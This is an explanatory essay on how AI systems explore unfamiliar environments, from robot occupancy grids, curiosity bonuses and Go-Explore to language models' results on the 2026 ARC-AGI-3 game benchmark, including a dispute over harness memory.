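Even with a reliable warning that it is uncertain, a system needs to know why, because the right response depends on the cause. It should ask for clarification if a question is ambiguous and search if it lacks a fact, but more information won't help it predict the toss of a fair coin. *EARS* notes that LLMs had trouble identifying the cause of their uncertainty in a 2025 test called ConfuseBench.

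If Claude 3.5 Haiku had declined the question about Karpathy's papers, its answer would have been honest but not very informative. A librarian who also couldn't name one of his papers would know that they needed a list of his publications, that his name and field were enough to find it, and which catalogue to search. The librarian knows how the missing information connects to things they already know.

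In the toy town, a traveller who says "I don't know the way to F" is right whether F lies just beyond the untested exit at E or across a river with no bridge. The statement therefore doesn't help the traveller choose which street to try first.

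## How can a system represent what it has not explored?

A traveller choosing which street to try first needs a record of the untried streets and where they start. Robots that map buildings have the same problem, and roboticists found a practical solution decades ago.

### Cells that a robot has not seen

In 1984, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had a cheap sonar sensor that Polaroid had developed for focusing cameras. Its beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo showed roughly how far away an object was but not its exact position. *Occupancy Grids in 1984*, from the university's Mobile Robot Lab, describes the solution, which was to map locations instead of objects. The engineers divided the robot's surroundings into a grid of cells and accumulated evidence about whether each cell was occupied.

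*Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation* (Elfes, 1989) describes a method in which each cell of a grid holds a probability that it is occupied, starting at 0.5. An echo from three metres away lowers this probability for the cells in between and raises it for cells about three metres away. Cells behind the obstacle keep their old value because the sensor can't see them.

Mapping software usually stores the log-odds of p instead of p itself, according to Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*:

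L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 gives L = 0, and the software adds a number to L for each new reading. A reading that would by itself raise p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. Two such readings bring L to 1.695, or a probability of about 0.845. The order of the readings doesn't matter. The calculation assumes the readings are independent, so if a robot stands still and receives the same misleading echo many times, it will calculate a wrong probability close to 0 or 1.

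Suppose one reading gives 0.7 and the next gives 0.3. They add 0.847 and −0.847, so L returns to zero and p to 0.5. Ten readings of each kind have the same result. A probability of 0.5 can therefore mean that the robot has never observed the cell, or that it has observed it 20 times with conflicting results, perhaps because the cell contains a door that people keep opening and closing. Another reading is valuable in the first case but probably not in the second.

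One remedy is to store the number of observations, n, next to L. The unseen cell then has the values (0, 0) and the cell with the door has (0, 20). Another remedy, called a belief function, divides 100% of belief among "occupied", "free" and "uncommitted". An unseen cell is 100% uncommitted. With the readings above, the uncommitted share falls to 43% after one reading of each kind and to 0.3% after ten of each.

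Berlenko and Krinkin found that the two approaches produced nearly identical maps and routes when both used the same assumptions about the sensor. Their tests covered only map accuracy and route planning, so they don't show how much a separate record of ignorance helps a robot decide where to look.

In 1997, the roboticist Brian Yamauchi proposed sending a robot to a frontier, a boundary between map cells it has mapped as free and cells it hasn't observed. The project page *Frontier-Based Exploration* shows a robot doing this in a cluttered office. The software groups neighbouring boundary cells into regions, ignores very small regions and plans a path to the nearest remaining one. The robot started in a hallway, went through a doorway, explored the office, then returned to the hallway and continued down it.

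The untested exit at E in the toy town is a frontier in this sense. Yamauchi's rule sends the robot to the nearest frontier without estimating how much it will learn there, so the robot might find only a small closet.

### Spaces without walls

Suppose engineers want to find the firing temperature and time that make a ceramic strongest, and each trial takes hours. They can treat each combination of temperature and time as a point in a space and assume that nearby points give similar results. A Gaussian process uses this assumption to predict the strength μ of every untested combination, with an uncertainty σ that grows with distance from the tested ones.

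Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to choose the next trial. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for trials that take minutes or hours and for problems with fewer than 20 adjustable quantities. One rule, called the upper confidence bound, is to pick the point x with the highest value of

μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

The constant β determines how much weight the score gives to uncertainty. If recipe A has a predicted strength of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and recipe B has a predicted strength of 6 and an uncertainty of 3, their scores with √β = 1 are 8.5 and 9, so the engineers should try B even though its predicted strength is lower. With √β = 0.5, the scores are 8.25 and 7.5, so they should try A. AlphaZero's score for a move has a similar form, with visit counts in place of σ.

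How quickly σ grows away from explored points depends on how similar the model assumes nearby points are. In a standard Gaussian process with a length scale of 1, one exact measurement at x = 0 reduces the uncertainty at x = 0.5 from 1 to 0.47. With a length scale of 10, which assumes similarity over longer distances, the same measurement reduces it to 0.05.

### Paying a program to visit new places

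In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Learning is difficult when rewards are rare. In the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps and must first fetch a key. An agent pressing buttons at random finds the key once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million.

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a state. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after 100.

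Exact counts don't work in a video game, since the same screen almost never appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate the probability of each screen and checked how much one more sighting changed that estimate. If the probability is ρ before the sighting and ρ′ after it, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one sighting raises a screen's probability from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the screen was nearly new. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. A new screen that resembles familiar ones can also have a high pseudo-count.

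Most earlier agents had scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. An agent given a bonus based on pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

### The noisy television

Another approach rewards the agent when it fails to predict what happens next. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of artificial curiosity in 1991. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested it in 54 environments in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), without rewarding the agents for points scored in the games. The agents still scored better than random play in at least 70% of the Atari games, and one discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. It probably helped that people design games to show players new things as they progress.

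Prediction errors can also come from randomness, which learning cannot remove. The researchers built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents that received only this reward never found it, while curious agents usually did. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, the curious agents learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal.

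A curious agent playing Montezuma's Revenge got stuck moving back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so the agent could never predict which side of the doorway it would end up on.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by giving the agent something else to predict. A network with fixed random parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to match those numbers on the screens the agent has seen. The second network's error is the bonus. It tends to be large on unfamiliar screens because networks do worse far from their training examples, so the method uses that weakness to detect novelty. The numbers depend only on the current screen, so the second network doesn't have to predict a random outcome.

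This removes one source of unlearnable error, but *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an agent that ignores a television flipping between a few preset images could still watch one forever if every image were new. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that restricting curiosity to things the agent can influence fails when the agent has the remote control.

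The ideal bonus would reward only the part of the error that the agent can reduce. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) approximate this by using an extra network to estimate how much error will remain in each place after training, and subtracting that estimate from the current error. They tested the method on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. The table gives the prediction error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

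| What the agent received a bonus for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Low visit counts | 5.59 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated unavoidable error | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true unavoidable error | 1.74 |

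A model that predicted "50% black" for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Random network distillation failed when it received the pixels but worked when it received the position. The result for visit counts shows that an unvisited place doesn't necessarily contain anything to learn. Random movement did well partly because the grid has no obstacles. Nobody has yet tested the new method in a complex environment.

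### Remembering how to get back

An agent can know that a place is worth exploring and still be unable to return to it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this happens. An agent may find two promising corridors, explore one, and forget how to reach the other. It may also try random actions on the way to a distant frontier and die before it arrives.

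The Go-Explore method keeps an archive of the states it has reached and the best sequence of actions it has found for reaching each one. It picks a promising state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, then explores from there and adds any new states. To keep the archive manageable, the program treats similar states as one cell. In the basic version, two screens belong to the same cell if they look the same after the program shrinks them to a coarse image.

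Go-Explore's memory also distinguishes it from ordinary tree search. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that an older form of tree search scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Each search in that older method began without a record of the states earlier searches had visited.

The table compares average scores on Montezuma's Revenge from the studies of random network distillation and Go-Explore.

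| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Bonus for prediction error | 400 |
| No exploration bonus | 2,497 |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with features chosen by people | 1,731,645 |

These scores are old, and the methods differed in more than their bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) found that pseudo-counts did as well as newer bonuses when the underlying agents were the same, although it left out other techniques that had contributed to random network distillation's score. Go-Explore returned to old states by reloading a saved game, which a robot in a building can't do. Ecoffet and colleagues later added a version that learns to return without reloading.

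A simulated robot arm is a better test of the value of returning. The arm received a reward only when it put an object on a particular shelf. The researchers gave the same definition of cells to Go-Explore and to an agent with a count-based bonus. Both methods kept a record of where they had been, but only Go-Explore used it to return there. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and controllers trained on its discoveries succeeded in 99% of trials. The other agent trained for 50 times as long, but it discovered only a fraction of the cells and never earned the reward.

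A good frontier doesn't guarantee a good plan either. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To finish, the player has to leave two easy doors shut and save the keys for two later ones. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did this, because opening a door brought an immediate reward and the bonus for saving a key was too small.

### What an experiment is expected to teach

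In principle, we can calculate how much an action should teach before taking it. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces this idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who used it in 1956 to compare experiments. Suppose a system has a set of hypotheses ψ, each with a probability. Their entropy H measures the overall uncertainty in bits, and eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits. *CO-BED* (2023) gives the expected information gain of an action a with possible outcomes y as

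EIG(a) = E[ H(ψ) − H(ψ | a, y) ]

The E means an average over the outcomes, weighted by how likely the system thinks they are.

Suppose the traveller in the toy town knows of eight untested exits and believes that exactly one of them leads to F. Testing one exit has a 1 in 8 chance of finding the right one. Otherwise seven possibilities remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits. The expected information gain is 3 − (7/8 × 2.81), or about 0.54 bits. Asking a reliable passer-by whether F lies north or south, with four exits on each side, would gain 1 bit.

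Watching a noisy television gives no information about the way to F, however unpredictable the picture is. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives an equivalent definition of information gain as the amount by which knowing the true hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The television's gain is zero because knowing the way to F wouldn't help predict the next picture. Information gain therefore solves the television problem in theory, but for large models it is usually too hard to calculate exactly.

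### The exit that is not on the list

Suppose F is on an island and can be reached only by ferry. The traveller tests seven exits, and all of them fail. According to the formula, the eighth exit must lead to F, so the traveller has no uncertainty left and testing it has an expected gain of zero. If the traveller goes there anyway and finds a dead end, an event with a probability of zero has happened. Bayes' rule can't be used to update the traveller's beliefs, because that would require dividing by zero.

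Every method in this section requires people to first supply a space, a measure of similarity or a set of hypotheses, and then marks what is unexplored within it. A flat occupancy grid has no cells for the floor above. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) describes Bayesian optimisation as a search within a bounded set, using a prior that someone chose beforehand. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) explicitly assumes that the true function comes from the Gaussian process used to model it. If the ceramic needs an additive that nobody listed among the adjustable quantities, no value of σ will indicate this.

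Go-Explore scored 40 times higher when people defined the cells by room, coordinates, level and keys held than when the cells were shrunken screens. Burda and colleagues called the choice of features for curiosity a "critical, yet open research problem". Roitblat's complaint that people draw the map before the machine searches it applies here.

A partial remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". If the traveller initially gives this possibility 10%, each of the eight exits gets 11.25%. After seven failures, the probability is 53% that the eighth exit leads to F and 47% that none of them do, so testing the last exit has an expected information gain of almost a full bit. If it fails, the traveller correctly concludes that the list was incomplete. But "none of the above" doesn't specify what the traveller would see at the harbour, so the formula gives no reason to go there.

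Economists use the term unawareness for cases where a person can't assign a probability to a possibility because they have never thought of it. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for how people should revise their probabilities when they discover such a possibility. They give it some probability and scale down the old ones without changing their ratios. If two explanations had 60% and 40%, and a third receives 20%, the first two drop to 48% and 32%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, or explain how anyone thinks of it.

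### When to add a new state

When the same action in the same place has different results, the system's representation may be missing a state. Suppose an agent records only its position, and a door opens on 50 of 100 attempts. The door may open at random, or it may open only when the agent is carrying a key. Burda and colleagues list randomness and missing information as separate causes of prediction error, but the error looks the same in both cases.

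To learn whether a key matters, the agent can compare its attempts to open the door with and without one. If the door opened on all 50 attempts with a key and on none without one, the agent should treat "at the door with a key" and "at the door without a key" as separate states. This works only if the agent recorded whether it had the key, or can find that in old screens, and has made enough attempts. After only five attempts, about 31 of 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features would match the results perfectly by luck, so the agent should test a promising feature with new experiments.

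Methods that avoid noise can make this problem worse. Bhaskara and Wang note that their estimate of unavoidable error also includes error that the agent's current model cannot reduce. They present this as an efficient use of a limited model, and that is true while the model stays fixed. But a door that needs a key the model does not record would look like a noisy television, and the bonus would steer the agent away from where it most needs a new concept.

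Program induction can enlarge the space of hypotheses. People supply a small programming language instead of a list of hypotheses, and the system looks for programs that explain the data. A few operations can generate endless programs, but long ones are very hard to find. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, makes some of them easier to find. It solves simple problems, looks for pieces of code that its solutions share, and adds those pieces to the language as new operations. In one example, it used operations it had added to write a short program that sorts a list. Written in the original operations, that program would have been 32 function calls long, far too long to find by brute force.

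In one sense DreamCoder never left its original space, since the long version of the sorting program was available from the beginning. Similarly, Lean could express the auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof before any model produced it. A concept can therefore be new in practice even if the language could already express it. This makes the problem of an incomplete space less hopeless, because a system with a sufficiently expressive language only has to search for concepts, not create them from nothing. The system still needs observations that the new concept would explain, and if its language omits a relevant measurement, it can't recover that measurement by combining the others.

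### Language models as explorers

LLMs can propose hypotheses that no engineer listed, such as a ferry, because their training text covers so many subjects. They have been less reliable at keeping track of what they have tried. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave several models a choice between options whose average rewards they could learn only by trial. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned in writing and the researchers' software gave it a summary of its past results. Like the number n in an occupancy grid, the summary recorded how much evidence the model had about each option.

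Other researchers have combined LLMs with the methods above. Intelligent Go-Explore, which Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune presented in 2025, keeps Go-Explore's archive but uses an LLM to identify promising states and select which discoveries to store. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, it reached a 100% success rate 70.8% faster than the best conventional graph search they tested. People no longer had to write rules for what counts as interesting, though the game has fixed and simple rules.

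BED-LLM, also from 2025, applies expected information gain to games such as Twenty Questions. An LLM proposes possible answers, the software removes those that conflict with the replies so far, and the system asks the question with the highest expected gain. It did better than LLMs that chose their own questions. The LLM can add possible answers during the game, but the system can still miss an answer that the LLM never proposes, and an estimate of information gain based on the proposed answers won't reveal the omission.

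### Five requirements

A system that explores deliberately needs five things, which different methods supply to different degrees:

1. **States.** The system must recognise a place when it returns by another route, and must keep places apart when the difference affects what happens next.
2. **Connections.** It must know which actions lead from one state to another, so that it can reach a frontier. Bayesian optimisation can do without these because engineers can try any recipe next, but a robot can't jump to any room.
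3. **Marks for the unobserved.** These must be separate from marks for conflicting or random results. A single probability isn't enough, but a probability with a count can be.
4. **A value for finding out.** The system must weigh what it expects to learn against the cost of the trip and the reward it could collect elsewhere. Otherwise it may watch the television or spend a key too early.
5. **A way to add new states.** It must notice when its present states can't explain the results, propose a distinction and test it. Without this, a traveller who has tried all eight exits will conclude that nobody can get to F.

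## Can today's systems work out an environment nobody has explained to them?

People can often work out an unfamiliar video game in a few minutes without a manual. They press buttons, notice what changes, guess the aim and make a plan. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, released a set of games to test whether AI systems can do the same. The best models scored below 1% that spring, but one scored 100% in November.

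### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI puzzle gives the solver a few examples of a hidden rule, and AI systems have become good at finding the rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second set of puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. But the designer of each puzzle has already chosen examples that reveal its rule, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the solver has to produce its own examples by acting.

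The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 handmade games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from a short list of actions, which may include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The testers tell a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

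*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games. In one, the player crosses a maze to a goal while disarming turrets. In the other, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path, so the player has to plan a path on which the ghost will later hold a switch open.

The designers relied only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and bounce off one another. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that no level after the first could be won by luck alone.

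Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The hidden games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so that practising on the public games helps less.

About 500 members of the public tested the games, with ten people trying each one. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level the first time they saw it. When the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers finished each one. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the recorded games that the average tester scored 48%.

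A system's score for a level is

(h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores 1%. The score for a level can't go much above 100%, so a lucky shortcut doesn't distort the average. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6, so a system that wins only the first level gets at most 1/21 of the credit, or about 5%.

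### How the models of spring 2026 failed

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the hidden games and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Both models failed to complete most levels, rather than just completing them slowly. The testers stop a model once it has taken five times as many actions as people on a level, so any level it completes earns at least about 4% of that level's credit. GPT-5.5 can therefore have completed at most about a tenth of the levels, counted by their weights.

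ARC Prize's staff used coding agents to compare 160 recorded games with correct strategies, then checked the findings by hand. The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth action and the key that applied paint by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero.

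Another failure was treating a new game as a familiar one, which fits Chollet's account of a model as a store of programs that a prompt retrieves. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It inferred how the whole game worked from a slight visual resemblance and spent its actions testing things that would matter only in Breakout.

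Models also won levels while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter there, but the next level required the player to push shapes into matching outlines. Opus extended its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. A person who wins by accident can make the same mistake, but might drop the theory after a few clicks did nothing.

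The two models failed in different ways. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then kept guessing that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. These descriptions come from the public games. The normal test did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the testers ran it in a special mode in which they asked it to explain itself.

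### From 8% to 100% in four months

The table shows scores on the hidden games that the foundation uses for commercial models. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The best scores for the last four models come from tests that used a harness suited to each developer's models. ARC Prize began reporting these tests in September.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Best score |
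|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. The rise began before the new harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten.

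ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a game with a carrying task, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn and the player's position, load and direction. In another game, where the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan with a number for each colour. Other notes listed which spot on the screen controlled which mechanism. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

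Together, such notes form a map in the sense used here. They identify a state, list what each action does to it, and let the model work out a route it has never taken. In May, Opus 4.7 found two of the connections in cd82 but did not use them to make a plan.

Astra's visible notes are weaker evidence than the teleportation test on the taxi model, in which researchers changed a stored position and the model acted on the false one. ARC Prize does not report changing Astra's notes to see whether its moves changed. But in the standard harness, the notes are the main thing Astra can carry from one move to the next, so its success on later levels must depend largely on them.

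Astra also needed little experience. With the harness made for OpenAI's models, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now reports that once a frontier model can work out a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

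The action count includes both exploring and carrying out a plan, so some of Astra's advantage may come from planning shorter routes once it knew the rules. But its exploring can't have been very wasteful if the two together took half as many actions as a person needs. People may also have tried things casually, because clicking takes almost no effort. Astra's play was much more expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed.

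### A dispute about forgetting

The foundation's first rule was that models should play with no special harness and no tools. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With one of them, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that a harness may contain its designers' knowledge of particular games, in which case the score would partly measure the designers. Roitblat makes the same criticism of AI in general.

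In July, OpenAI objected that the official harness was handicapping its models. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised a long record instead of cutting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

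These objections concern different kinds of harness. Keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about ghosts or turrets, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. Chollet welcomed the work, according to The Decoder. He saw "a potential parity issue" in testing each company's models with different settings, but found it acceptable if testers report the settings and cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

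Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from one model on one set of games, so they show that memory matters a great deal. The amount of reasoning per move matters much less once the model can keep it:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

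In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

We can't tell from the comparison which kind of memory Astra was missing. Keeping the reasoning state restores its theory of the rules, its unfinished plans and its record of what it has tried, all at once, and the summaries also change how it handles a long game. Outsiders can't read the preserved state, so they know least about what the model retained in the runs where it did best. With notes alone, it might have lost a rule, repeated a failed experiment or made a mistake while working everything out again. A person who had to rely on notes after every move would probably do worse too.

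The dispute also makes the May failures harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 kept generating questions about what kind of game it was playing. This may have been because it could not commit to a theory, as ARC Prize thought, or because it lost its reasoning after each move.

### Giving a model the complete record

Fox and colleagues tested one kind of memory more directly. They gave a coding agent, a model that can write and run programs, a log of every action and the resulting board, which it could search with code. They tested this method, called PRO-LONG, on the 25 public games, with up to 500 actions per game. The table shows GPT-5.5's average scores.

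| What the agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, could only read it | 23.1% |
| Log and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, text search and Python programs | 38.3% |
| Log and all tools | 41.2% |

The log helped little if the agent could only read it. Some logs ran to more than 320,000 lines, so the agent needed programs to find the few lines that mattered, such as those recording a change in score. The agent's own notes added little once it had the log. When the researchers deleted all its files except the log after each turn, its score fell only to 40.7%.

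The log helped most in games where the current screen doesn't show everything that matters. In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five attempts with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The agent wrote a program that predicted how each move would change the positions of the blocks, and added a variable for a switch when a later level introduced one. It then used the program to search through possible positions and found routes of more than 50 actions. AlphaZero needed people to write the rules of chess before it could search, whereas this agent worked out the rules of its game by playing.

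An agent can also check such a program against the log. While playing another game, Anthropic's Fable 5 replayed its recorded actions in its own simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule that didn't fit. Opus 4.7 didn't do this in ka59, and it kept a false theory because the theory had once led to a win. A program that reproduces every recorded board may still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't tried, just as many curves pass through the same three points. But when a new mismatch appears, the agent can see where its theory fails.

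The log made little difference in cd82 because the board shows nearly everything the player needs. ARC Prize's study of GPT-5.5's replays found that the model had mistaken the game for one about sand or flood-filling. With coding tools, GPT-5.5 played it well even without the log. Its parameters were the same, so the bare model's failure in May did not show the limit of what a system built on it could do.

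Stronger models have nearly solved the public games. Fable 5 with the log scored 94.6% in a single run with up to 2,000 actions per game, and 97.4% when the researchers repeated several games and kept the better result. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against past observations and plan with it. Their score of about 99% includes second attempts by a different model at games where the first scored below 80. Keeping the better score from repeated games makes these results less comparable with the human baseline, which comes from people's first encounter with a game. The public games are also easier, and harness designers can look at them beforehand.

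### Open agents and smaller models

The competition tests harnesses more strictly, because the games are hidden and each program must run offline on one graphics card for at most nine hours. In June, ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize to The Duck, an agent from Tufa Labs that used a small open model and played by writing Python programs. Tufa Labs found that the model played better when it improvised than when it was given handmade tools. The runner-up, Reki, kept a simple record of failed experiments. If clicking on a type of object never changed anything, Reki stopped choosing that type for the rest of the level.

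*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later agent that keeps a fuller record. It tests each hypothesis about a game's rules with a short series of actions, then records in its files whether the hypothesis was confirmed or ruled out. It also saves reusable programs in these files, which remain available after older parts of its conversation have gone. The list of rejected hypotheses keeps the agent from testing them again. Unlike an occupancy grid, the list needs no fixed set of cells because the model can add a hypothesis at any time, but it doesn't include hypotheses the model hasn't thought of.

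Frieder's agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder compressed its 176-billion-parameter model to fit the hardware. The model did not train on the test games, though one version had extra training on the agent's earlier play. Frieder credits many choices working together, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%. The grand prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed.

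Many other small or cheap models still do very badly, even some that are good at the older puzzles:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have nearly the same score on ARC-AGI-2, but one scores 28 times as much as the other on ARC-AGI-3. How well a model works out a rule from examples chosen for it is evidently a poor guide to how well it can find the examples itself. Some of the gap may come from memory settings, as it did for OpenAI's models, and some from training aimed at the older puzzles.

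Systems may also differ in how accurately they perceive the board. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) is subtitled *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*, and Tufa Labs also attributed some of its gains to giving the model images of the board. The foundation had reached the opposite conclusion about frontier models, because Opus 4.6 could reach 97.1% on one game with the usual text format once it had the right harness. Perception may well limit small models more than large ones.

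### Exploration in a closed world

Astra's result could mean that AI systems can now explore in general, or only that they can explore small games with fixed rules.

A strong argument for the broad conclusion is that Astra had to find the goal as well as the route. Go-Explore and the curious agents of the previous section needed a great many steps to learn, and people had to define their rewards or decide which states counted as the same. Astra received a grid of colours and a list of actions, and needed fewer moves than most people. Roitblat predicted that current models could not switch by themselves between feeling along the floor for a diamond and looking for the light switch. Players of these games must constantly decide whether to keep testing the controls or act on a theory, and no designer told Astra when to switch.

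One objection is that Astra might have practised on similar games. A developer could have a model generate thousands of them, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the testers' prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's account of Astra does not describe the system's training data.

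Such practice would bring the hidden games closer to the training distribution, but Astra would still have had to discover each game's rules by playing, because the games differ too much from one another for a stored solution to work. Practice would explain how Astra learned to explore, and it would give less reason to expect the same skill in environments that don't resemble puzzle games.

The format makes exploring easier than usual. The player has a list of every possible action, and the game doesn't change while the player thinks. A player who reaches a dead end can restart the level, and someone has checked that a solution exists. ARC Prize stresses that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals".

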